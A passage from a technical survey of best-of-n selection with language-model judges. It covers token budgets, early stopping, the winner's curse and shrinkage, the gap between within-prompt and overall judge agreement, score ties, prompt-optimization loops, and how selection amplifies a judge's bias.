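Judging can be worthwhile at smaller token budgets if the verdicts are short. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of a few thousand tokens per problem, counting everything the model reads or writes. Its program samples until one answer clearly leads or new answers become rare. In the second case, it uses the remaining tokens for pairwise comparisons, in which the same model names the better candidate with a single letter. Nearly all the tokens in a comparison go to rereading the problem and both candidates.

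On the same pools of candidates, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, this judging raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 58.4% with majority voting to 60.5%. It corrected 25.1% of the errors for which the pool contained the right answer, and changed 2.2% of the right answers to wrong ones. At an average of about 2,500 tokens, however, the method scored 0.2 points below a version of majority voting that stops early. At about 3,850 tokens, it scored 1.4 points above another method that uses a judge, so that result is better evidence for flexible timing than for judging itself.

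Majority voting works only if different candidates can give the same final answer. It can choose between 9:05 and 9:15 for the train question, but not between eight poems. For open-ended prompts, the practical alternatives are to judge more candidates with a judge that uses little compute, or fewer candidates with one that uses more.

### New attempts or revisions

A model can use tokens to criticize and rewrite its first attempt instead of starting again. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared such methods with majority voting, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 problems from each of two maths benchmarks. For each method, Mirzaei counted all the tokens the model wrote, including its criticism, and estimated the accuracy of majority voting with the same number of tokens.

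No method was reliably better than majority voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Seven of the ten involved revision, and in the other three the model picked the best of its own eight samples. The table gives results for the largest model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Majority voting at the same cost |
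|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Three rounds of criticism and rewriting | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Three rounds of reflection and a new attempt | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Eight samples, the model picks one | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

Criticism and rewriting used almost five times as many tokens as a single attempt and did not improve results. Larger models were better at picking among samples. For the smallest model, counting votes on the same eight samples beat the model's own choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks. For the largest model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

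The smallest model picked the first of the eight candidates about three-quarters of the time. Chang and colleagues had their model compare two candidates at a time, repeatedly and in random order, which may explain why judging worked better for them. Counting input tokens would make the picking method look worse, because the model has to reread all eight solutions.

These models are small, and none had been trained for long reasoning. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to check their work within a thought may revise more effectively. New attempts have another advantage for training on preference pairs, because they supply independent losers as well as a winner.

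### Stopping weak candidates early

A developer can save compute by stopping weak candidates before they are finished. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) scores partial outputs with a reward model and stops the least promising ones. This works only as well as partial scores predict final ones, which according to the paper is likely to vary from prompt to prompt. The method could stop a thought that begins with a wrong idea before it reaches the correction.

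Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a method that needs no reward model. It generates all candidates until no two are identical, then continues each for 20 more tokens. At every step, it compares the model's internal states and records which candidate is most similar to the others. The model finishes only the candidate recorded most often. In an example with five candidates, the selection was complete after 38 tokens per candidate, and the full output had 359. The method generated 511 tokens in total, compared with 1,795 if all five candidates had been completed at that length.

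The method reduced cache memory by over 90% with ten or more candidates and waiting time by about half, with accuracy similar to or better than that of complete best-of-n. With eight candidates, the memory saving cannot exceed 87.5%, because one of the eight still has to reach full length. The method favors a typical candidate, which may not be the best. If seven candidates for the train question simply subtract 25 minutes and one also considers ticket checks, the method will probably drop the unusual one. The unfinished candidates also work poorly in preference pairs, since they contain no answer to reject.

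Another option is to cut a thought short and have the model answer immediately. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) did this when a thought showed patterns associated with failure. Token use fell by 30–69% across three models, but the share of coding tasks solved on the first attempt also fell, by 1.2–7.4 percentage points.

### A different n for each prompt

Easy prompts may need only one or two candidates. A simple rule is to draw candidates one at a time and stop at the first whose score passes a threshold. If a share $q$ of candidates pass, this takes $1/q$ draws on average. If scores are normally distributed and 19% of candidates pass, the accepted candidate has the same expected score as the best of eight, and finding it takes about five draws on average.

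*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested such a rule with a learned scorer. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to reach a target number, the rule was more accurate with an average of about two draws than majority voting with early stopping was at any budget.

The calculation assumes the developer knows the score distribution for each prompt. With one threshold for all prompts, sampling stops at a mediocre candidate on easy prompts and may never stop on hard ones without a limit on n. The developer also has to draw candidates one at a time or in small batches, so the wait can be longer even though total compute is lower. A single high score caused by judge error also ends the search.

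Developers can also score only part of an existing pool. A random sample of m from N candidates includes the best one with probability m/N, so scoring two of eight finds it only a quarter of the time. The loss in quality is often smaller than that, because the second- or third-best candidate may be nearly as good. In *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026), scoring a small fraction of the candidates came close to the quality of scoring all of them and cut scoring time by an estimated factor of 1.9 to 8. If the candidates don't exist yet, generating only as many as the judge will score also saves the compute needed to generate the rest.

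### Judging only some steps

For long tasks, a program can compare alternatives for single steps instead of comparing complete attempts. Zou and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to score a coding agent's next action. The agent proposes alternatives only if the score is low, and the judge then picks one. They tested this with MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 real software issues.

| Method | Issues solved | Cost relative to no judging |
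|---|---|---|
| No judging | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| Model judges every step itself | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| Model picks one of three complete attempts | 75.85% | 3.50 |
| Small judge, 3.43% of steps compared | 77.20% | 1.09 |

At least one of three complete attempts succeeded for 82.2% of the issues, so the model that picked among them missed many successes. The small judge's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because results varied by about a percentage point between runs and the cost figure excludes the small judge itself, which scores every proposed action. The main risk is that the judge approves a bad action, since the agent then never considers an alternative.

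In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how often a judge checks partial solutions to maths problems. Scores often barely changed from one step to the next, so many checks added little. With a strong maths model, checking every third step reached about 88% accuracy, while checking every step reached 87.5% and used four times the compute. On the same benchmark, a weaker model did best with a check at every step. Adapting the interval to the task and compute budget raised accuracy by up to 3.6% over best-of-n and used over 52% less compute.

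### Scores without a judge

The model's own token probabilities can serve as a score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the probabilities are from treating every token in the vocabulary as equally likely. For an output of $m$ tokens and a vocabulary of $W$ tokens, their score is

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{mW}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\log\big(W\,p_{ij}\big)$$

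where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. The score is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the model becomes more certain. In the toy customer-service system from the first section, the step at temperature 1 has a self-certainty of about 0.60. The score costs almost nothing, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

Choosing the candidate with the highest self-certainty gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an average accuracy of 52.7% on four maths and code-reasoning benchmarks. Taking the first usable answer gave 47.9%, and majority voting gave 56.2%. A vote that gives more weight to candidates with higher self-certainty reached 56.5%. Self-certainty is a weak substitute for voting when answers are easy to compare, but it works for writing code even when every candidate may be different.

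Kang and colleagues warn that a few candidates with misleadingly high certainty can distort the selection. Training on the selected candidates could make this worse by reinforcing confident mistakes.

### Paying once or at every use

Using best-of-n in training adds computation once, rather than with every user prompt. By the estimate above, four training rounds with pointwise judging take about 20 × 10^18 operations. Best-of-eight for a user requires seven extra candidates and eight scores per prompt, or about 0.00014 × 10^18 operations. Training therefore takes less computation after roughly 140,000 user prompts, which a popular service could receive within hours. This comparison leaves out failed training runs, the evaluation of intermediate versions and staff time.

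The comparison assumes that both options give equally good answers. A trained model has to generalize from its training prompts, while selection at inference works on the user's actual prompt. For a rare and difficult request, generating eight candidates can therefore make sense even after training. A developer who replaces the model also has to repeat the training.

A thinking model must still generate its thoughts every time it is used. After one round with the specific prompt, thought and answer together averaged 3,044 characters, only 9% more than the baseline's answers without thoughts. But about half of this is the thought, so the user waits for about 400 tokens before the answer begins. *Thinking LLMs* provides no way to control the length of the thoughts.

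## Random scoring errors and the overrated winner

The gains from extra candidates in the previous two sections are mostly gains in the judge's score, and a high score is partly luck. If a judge happens to overrate one of eight candidates, that candidate is more likely to win. This effect, called the winner's curse, makes the winner's score too high on average, even if the judge overrates candidates as often as it underrates them.

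### How much of the winner's lead is real

A simple model treats the score of candidate $i$ as its true quality plus noise:

$$S_i = Q_i + e_i$$

The error $e_i$ is random and averages zero. Suppose that, among the candidates for one prompt, quality has variance $v_Q$ and the error has variance $v_e$, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. A high score can come from a good candidate or from a lucky error, so the best guess of a candidate's quality lies between its score and the average quality $m$:

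$$\mathbb{E}[Q_i \mid S_i] = m + h\,(S_i - m), \qquad h = \frac{v_Q}{v_Q + v_e}$$

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The factor $h$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality.

Let $\kappa_n$ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for n = 8. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate averages $\kappa_n\sqrt{v_Q+v_e}$, and its true lead averages $h$ times as much. If the two variances are equal, the best of eight has an average measured lead of about 2.0 standard deviations of quality and an average true lead of about 1.0. The table shows other amounts of noise, also for n = 8 and in standard deviations of quality.

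| Noise variance ÷ quality variance | h | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.18 | 0.64 |

Larger random errors in a judge's scores raise the winner's score on average but lower its actual quality. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether they vary because the candidates differ in quality or because the judge is erratic.

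For the train question, the four scores average 0.425, and candidate A leads with 0.7. If $h$ is 0.5, the best guess of A's quality is about 0.56. Shrinkage moves all four scores towards the average by the same proportion, so A still wins. The order can change only if some scores are more reliable than others, for instance because the judge has scored C many times and A once. If $h$ is 0.9 for C and 0.2 for A, their adjusted scores are 0.49 and 0.48, so C wins.

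*SAGE* (2026) applies the same correction to prompt edits. The true effects of the edits had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average standard error of a measured effect was 3.05%, so $h$ was about 0.28 for a typical edit. Because the edits helped by 1.02% on average, a measured gain of 7% would shrink to about 2.7%.

In a preference pair, the loser's score is misleading too, because the lowest of several noisy scores is too low on average. When quality and scoring error have equal variances, the rejected candidate is the better one in 25% of pairs for n = 2, but in only about 4% for n = 8 if the highest and lowest scorers are paired. Extra candidates therefore make the labels more reliable, which fits the wider margins that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

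### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed the same effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and a manager picks the option with the highest estimate. It showed that the manager should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, and proposed shrinkage as a remedy. The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions and tenders, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated its cost.

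The effect doesn't depend on normal distributions, as a short proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option with the highest true value. With true values $\mu$ and estimates $v$,

$$\mu_k - v_k \;\le\; \mu_k - v_m \;\le\; \mu_m - v_m$$

The first inequality holds because $k$ has the highest estimate, and the second because $m$ has the highest true value. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the winner's true value minus its estimate, therefore averages zero or less. It averages zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to the best option.

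The winner's estimate can be too high even when the choice is good. In their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose neighbouring true values differ by a fixed amount. If all three options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, but choosing it loses nothing. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the overstatement is 0.54 and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. If they differ by three, the overstatement is 0.07 and the winner is the best option 98% of the time.

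*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, makes the same distinction between choosing an option and estimating its value. The loss from missing the best option depends only on which option someone picks, not on its estimated value. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) similarly describes the curse as a problem with the optimistic estimate, not with the decision.

DPO doesn't use the size of the scores, so an inflated score does no further harm to training once the judge has chosen, but it can still mislead the developer. *Llama 2* used the gap between the highest and the median score to estimate the potential gain from training, and noise widens that gap. Noise also inflates the winners' average score, so a rise in that average is weak evidence of progress.

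### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

How well a judge selects depends on the noise among candidates for the same prompt, which common tests of judges don't isolate. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured it on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. GPT-5 gave each of four answers per prompt a score from 0 to 100. The answers came from Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and each had a stored reference score that stood in for true quality. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

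$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

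An invented example with two prompts shows how this can happen.

| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The correlation over the four answers is 0.99 because the judge correctly gives lower scores to answers to the hard prompt. But it picks the worse answer to each prompt. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so scoring the hard prompt's answers lower doesn't help the judge pick the better one.

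In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores lowered the correlation between judge and reference from 0.47 to 0.27. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

In the model of quality plus noise, the within-prompt correlation and the expected recovery both equal $\sqrt{h}$. At a correlation of 0.27, only about 7% of the variance in scores within a prompt would reflect quality. The highest-scoring of eight candidates would then have a true lead of 0.38 standard deviations, about the same as the higher-scoring of two candidates under a judge whose within-prompt correlation is 0.70.

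Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. Recovery was close to the within-prompt correlation for each judge, as the model predicts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
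| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A weak result with one judge therefore doesn't show that judges in general perform poorly. Results also depend on the pool of answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main benchmark, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers.

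Candidates in best-of-n training all come from one model and may be harder to tell apart than answers from different models. One pilot used four samples from Llama-3.3-70B per prompt, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-5.2 as reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. This recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot had 24 prompts. On 512 maths problems with answer keys, recovery was about 30%.

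Recalibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't solve the problem. On average across the five judges, this kind of recalibration raised the overall correlation by 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

Agreement across prompts matters if a developer pools the answers to many prompts and trains on the highest-scoring share of the pool. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this kind of selection with reward models. In one set of experiments, the reward model with the highest within-prompt accuracy selected a lower-rated set of answers than a model that had also learned the average rating for each prompt. Subtracting an estimated average from each prompt's scores made the selected answers less helpful. The right test of a judge therefore depends on whether candidates compete only with others for the same prompt.

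### When tied scores leave the choice to chance

The judge in the main benchmark could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. It gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 66.5% of the time, while the reference scores tied for only 16.1% of pairs. If candidates tie for the top score, the program picks one of them at random. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection yields 0.90, but a judge that gives all four the same score yields 0.74 on average, the same as picking at random without a judge.

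*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same bunching of scores among 12 judges. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often scored above 8, and rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Ratings also changed between runs, about a quarter of the time even for the most consistent judges.

A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra levels. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways to turn a judge's probabilities for the possible scores into a single score. Taking the most probable score produced the most ties, and extending the scale from 9 to 99 levels didn't help this method, though it greatly reduced ties for other methods that return whole numbers. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, recovered information that the ties had hidden. For example, two candidates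 whose most probable score is 8 may have averages of 7.8 and 8.3. Landesberg ran the judge at temperature 0, which normally returns the most probable output, so this may explain why a 101-level scale still produced so many ties.

Pairwise judging avoids most ties by asking the judge to pick a winner. On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate scores with its direct choices between the two answers. With direct choices, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference had a preference, the judge almost always chose a winner, and 78.5% of these choices were right, so it could evidently distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was unhelpful, and these easy pairs raised the recovery figures.

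These results are for best-of-two and don't necessarily hold for larger pools. In a test with four candidates, pairwise judging with all six comparisons did worse than pointwise judging and used more than twice as many tokens.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, pointwise | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

An earlier analysis of 3,741 prompts had instead favored pairwise judging, with recovery of 51.3% compared with 20.7% for pointwise. But only 0.02% of those prompts had all six comparisons. The complete test is small, and its pointwise result for GPT-5 is far above the 21.0% in the main benchmark, so neither test establishes which method is better. The complete test also compared each pair only once, so a preference for the first or second position could not cancel out. *Time to REFLECT* found that judges were less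 accurate on groups of candidates than on single pairs, which is another reason to test a judge with the n that training will use.

### Scoring each candidate more than once

If errors vary randomly between runs, averaging $r$ independent scores per candidate reduces the noise variance to $v_e/r$. With equal variances and n = 8, using four scores per candidate instead of one raises $h$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and the winner's true lead from 1.01 to 1.27 standard deviations. Sixteen candidates with one score each would give about the same lead, 1.25. This would take 16 judge calls instead of 32 but require generating eight more candidates. Which option takes less compute depends on the length of the thoughts and the size of the judge.

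*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores for each answer in a single call and keeps the answer with the highest average. In a 500-prompt pilot by Landesberg, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for the top score from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%. This took 20 scores per prompt instead of four. An adaptive rule scored every answer once, then rescored the top two if their scores were close. In a simulation on the same data, 51.0% of its picks were correct, with an average of 7.7 scores per prompt.

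The small gain suggests that random variation between runs was only part of the judge's error. Averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as a fixed preference for long answers. It also doesn't help with an ordinary reward model, which always gives the same text the same score.

### A fresh score for the winner

Scoring the winner again gives a less biased estimate of its quality. The first score is high partly because of the random error that helped the candidate win, but the error in a second, independent score had no influence on the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the second score is unbiased if the individual estimates are. In a training round with 5,000 prompts, rescoring every winner takes 5,000 judge calls, compared with 40,000 for the original selection from eight candidates per prompt.

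A second score corrects the reported figure but doesn't change which candidate was selected. A developer could instead use both sets of scores to select better winners, but would then have no independent score left for the estimate. The second score must also be independent of the first, which with a reward model requires a different judge or an answer key.

Splitting a test set can serve the same purpose. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tests whether a prompt optimizer discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. Comparing the returned prompt with the top scorer on the test would exaggerate the loss, because the top score is the highest of 5 to 17 noisy results. The paper therefore picks the best prompt on one half of the test examples and compares it with the returned prompt on the other half. The average loss over 200 such splits was −0.001 in accuracy, or practically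 zero.

### Loops that keep the best instruction

The winner's curse can build up if a program selects repeatedly on the same test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models revise their own instructions to improve them. In each of 20 generations, the model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The program tested them on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. A separate set of 600 items was held out as a check. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), recognizing the purpose of messages to a bank (Banking77) and solving maths problems (GSM8K).

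These loops select instructions rather than thoughts and answers. Their scores come from answer keys, and they are noisy because a small set of items may happen to suit one instruction. Training on selected candidates could therefore lead to quite different numbers. In both cases, though, the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is, so it is a poor measure of progress.

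Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and planned tests before running the main study, which had eight runs per setting. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy improved on the held-out items and how far the final score on the selection items exceeded held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Excess score, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess score, 256 items |
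|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. More items also led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on the other two tasks. On Banking77, the reported scores improved greatly in the loops with 16 items, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

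One cause is that most rewrites were harmful. In separate runs that tested every version on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the current instruction. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The program accepts the rewrite only if the error exceeds +5 points, and such errors average about 7.6 points. An accepted rewrite therefore appears to raise accuracy by about 2.6 points on average, although it lowers accuracy by 5.

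The formula for the winner's curse needs an extra term because the program compares all four rewrites with the same current instruction. If that instruction scored too low on the test items by chance, every rewrite looks too good by comparison. If it was chosen because of a lucky score, every rewrite looks too bad, and good ones may lose to it, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in.

With fresh test items, the average overstatement should match the noise model's prediction, and it did for changes accepted in the first generation. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points and the predicted value was 9.0, although the two differed by several points in individual settings. The gains from later changes were overstated by less than the model predicted, which is consistent with lock-in.

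Thought Preference Optimization is less exposed to this build-up than an instruction loop, which depends on a single winner at a time. Each round uses new prompts, and training combines thousands of winners, so independent scoring errors partly cancel out. Choosing between versions of the model within a round is more like the instruction loop. *Thinking LLMs* used 1,500 validation prompts for this choice. The selected version's validation score is also somewhat too high, but with so many prompts the random part of the excess should be small.

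Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a newer program that evolves prompts. When GEPA started from an already strong prompt and selected on 16 items with Qwen3.5-4B, validation scores rose by 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77. Held-out scores rose by 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. If proposals have an average true effect of $\mu$, and the errors are independent, shrinkage gives a threshold for the measured gain:

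$$\text{accept if the measured gain exceeds } -\mu\,\frac{v_e}{v_Q}$$

Here $v_Q$ is the variance of the proposals' true effects. If proposals lower accuracy by 5 points on average and the two variances are equal, a proposal is more likely to help than to harm only if its measured gain is more than 5 points.

Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the greedy rule, which accepts any measured improvement. The first used shrinkage, with estimates of $\mu$ and $v_Q$ from a pilot run. The second chose a rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third was a standard significance test.

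For single decisions on fresh sets of 16 items, the shrinkage rule beat the greedy rule by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. Over whole runs with 16 reused items, the shrinkage rule, the split test and the significance test all failed to reliably beat the greedy rule. Final accuracy was 2.1 points lower with the shrinkage rule and 1.6 points lower with the split test, but neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, the significance test lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 points with the larger one. With the smaller model, it accepted only two changes in eight runs, while the greedy rule accepted 22.

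Lock-in may explain why a stricter acceptance rule didn't help. If luck raised the current instruction's score, the greedy rule is already hard to satisfy, and a stricter rule mainly rejects real improvements. Drawing new test items in every generation removes this advantage, but in one small experiment the greedy rule then accepted twice as many changes and ended with a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

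A developer of best-of-n training could set a similar threshold and drop pairs with close scores. This would remove some mislabelled pairs, but also many correct ones, including comparisons between similar candidates. The instruction loops are a reason to test such a rule over several complete rounds, since a rule that improves single decisions may not improve the final model.

### Correcting the reported gain

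Fresh test items were more useful for reporting progress than for accepting changes. Hu and Tang took three estimates of a loop's total gain after 19 generations and compared them with the gain on other held-out items. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection items. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Estimate | Average bias | Typical error | Extra evaluations |
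|---|---|---|---|
| Scores used for selection | +10.8 | 15.5 | 0 |
| The same scores after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 64 fresh items | 0.0 | 5.7 | 128 |

Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average bias, but it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks. It uses differences between the four rewrites in a generation, so it can't correct for luck that they all share. The fresh items took 128 evaluations, about a tenth of what the loop had already used, because the program had to test both the first and the latest instruction. Even then, the typical error was nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take several hundred fresh items.

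## How selection magnifies the judge's own preferences

A judge that gives long answers higher scores pushes the model toward them on every prompt, while random errors in its scores mostly cancel out.

### A score with a preference in it

The earlier model of a score as quality plus noise needs one more term:

$$S_i = Q_i + b X_i + e_i$$

Here $X_i$ is a feature unrelated to quality, such as length or tone, measured in standard deviations from the average candidate for the prompt. The number $b$ is how much one standard deviation of the feature adds to the score. Suppose that quality, feature and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances $v_Q$, 1 and $v_e$. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is then

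$$\frac{\kappa_n v_Q}{\sqrt{v_Q+b^2+v_e}}\ \text{ in quality,} \qquad \frac{\kappa_n b}{\sqrt{v_Q+b^2+v_e}}\ \text{ in the feature,}$$

where $\kappa_n$ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the bias term 0.5 and noise 1, the score has a standard deviation of 1.5. With n = 8, the winner is on average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.47 above the mean in the irrelevant feature.

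| Candidates | Scores averaged per candidate | Gain in quality | Gain in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 16 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

The gain in the feature is half the gain in quality in every row. Drawing more candidates or averaging more scores raises both gains by the same factor, so reducing noise in the scores also strengthens selection for the feature the judge favors.

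Averaging is still worthwhile for a single selection because it raises the quality gain from 0.95 to 1.24, whereas removing only the bias would raise it to 1.01. In training, though, averaging also makes the training pairs reflect the judge's preference for the feature more consistently. If a developer pairs the highest-scoring of eight candidates with the lowest-scoring one, the chosen candidate has more of the feature in about 76% of pairs with one score per candidate, and in about 83% with 16 scores averaged. If training reproduced the winners perfectly and the candidates stayed as varied as before, four rounds with single scores would raise the average amount of the feature by 1.9 standard deviations.

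### The errors that more judging leaves behind

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much extra judging can reduce a judge's error. They had two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, write 128 candidates per problem and then score their own work. The problems came from competition maths, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answers. The ranking error is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate in which the incorrect candidate scores at least as high as the correct one.

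If $p$ is the probability that the judge gets a particular pair wrong, then

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias here means any ranking error that the judge makes repeatedly, such as favoring length or a particular style, or overlooking a plausible mistake.

Suppose the correct candidate in a pair has the higher average score, but the judge's scores fluctuate enough that it gets the pair wrong 20% of the time. Averaging many scores brings the error probability $p$ down to 0, and the squared bias falls from 0.04 to 0 along with the variance. If the incorrect candidate has the higher average score and the judge is wrong 80% of the time, averaging raises $p$ to 1 and the squared bias from 0.64 to 1. Averaging removes errors on the pairs the judge usually gets right and makes it consistently wrong on the others, which explains why the measured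 bias fell at first and then levelled off.

When the number of scoring rounds rose from 10 to 20, the variance fell by 19–28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a curve to the variance and estimated that bias would make up 91–99% of the error with unlimited rounds. The curve fitted closely, but no experiment tested the extrapolation.

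Their method, SCORPIO (Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions), shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four and has the judge score the candidates in each group in one call. It repeats this with new random groups and averages each candidate's scores. One pass over 128 candidates takes 32 calls instead of the 128 needed for pointwise judging, although each call is longer.

On maths and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the stronger of two alternatives, pointwise scoring and a tournament of pairwise comparisons. On programming, all three methods did about equally well. Where SCORPIO saved money, it matched the stronger alternative's best accuracy for 17–42% less in total, including the cost of writing the candidates. Gains on programming were larger, at 10 and 11 points, when the researchers used SCORPIO to drop unfinished solutions or to choose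 which candidates a model should combine into new ones.

One maths problem shows why scoring in groups can help. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. The answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 candidates, 67 gave 576 and 45 gave the right answer, so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. When the judge scored one of the wrong candidates by itself 20 times, it gave 10 points in 19 of the trials, so averaging these scores would not expose the error. In random groups of four, the same candidate received 1 or 2 points in 17 of 20 trials. In one of these groups, the judge compared the conflicting final answers and found the unjustified assumption.

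Even with group scoring, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one candidate was correct. Groups of eight reduced variance faster than groups of four but increased bias on programming problems. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts at command-line tasks, its accuracy was about 9 points below the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt.

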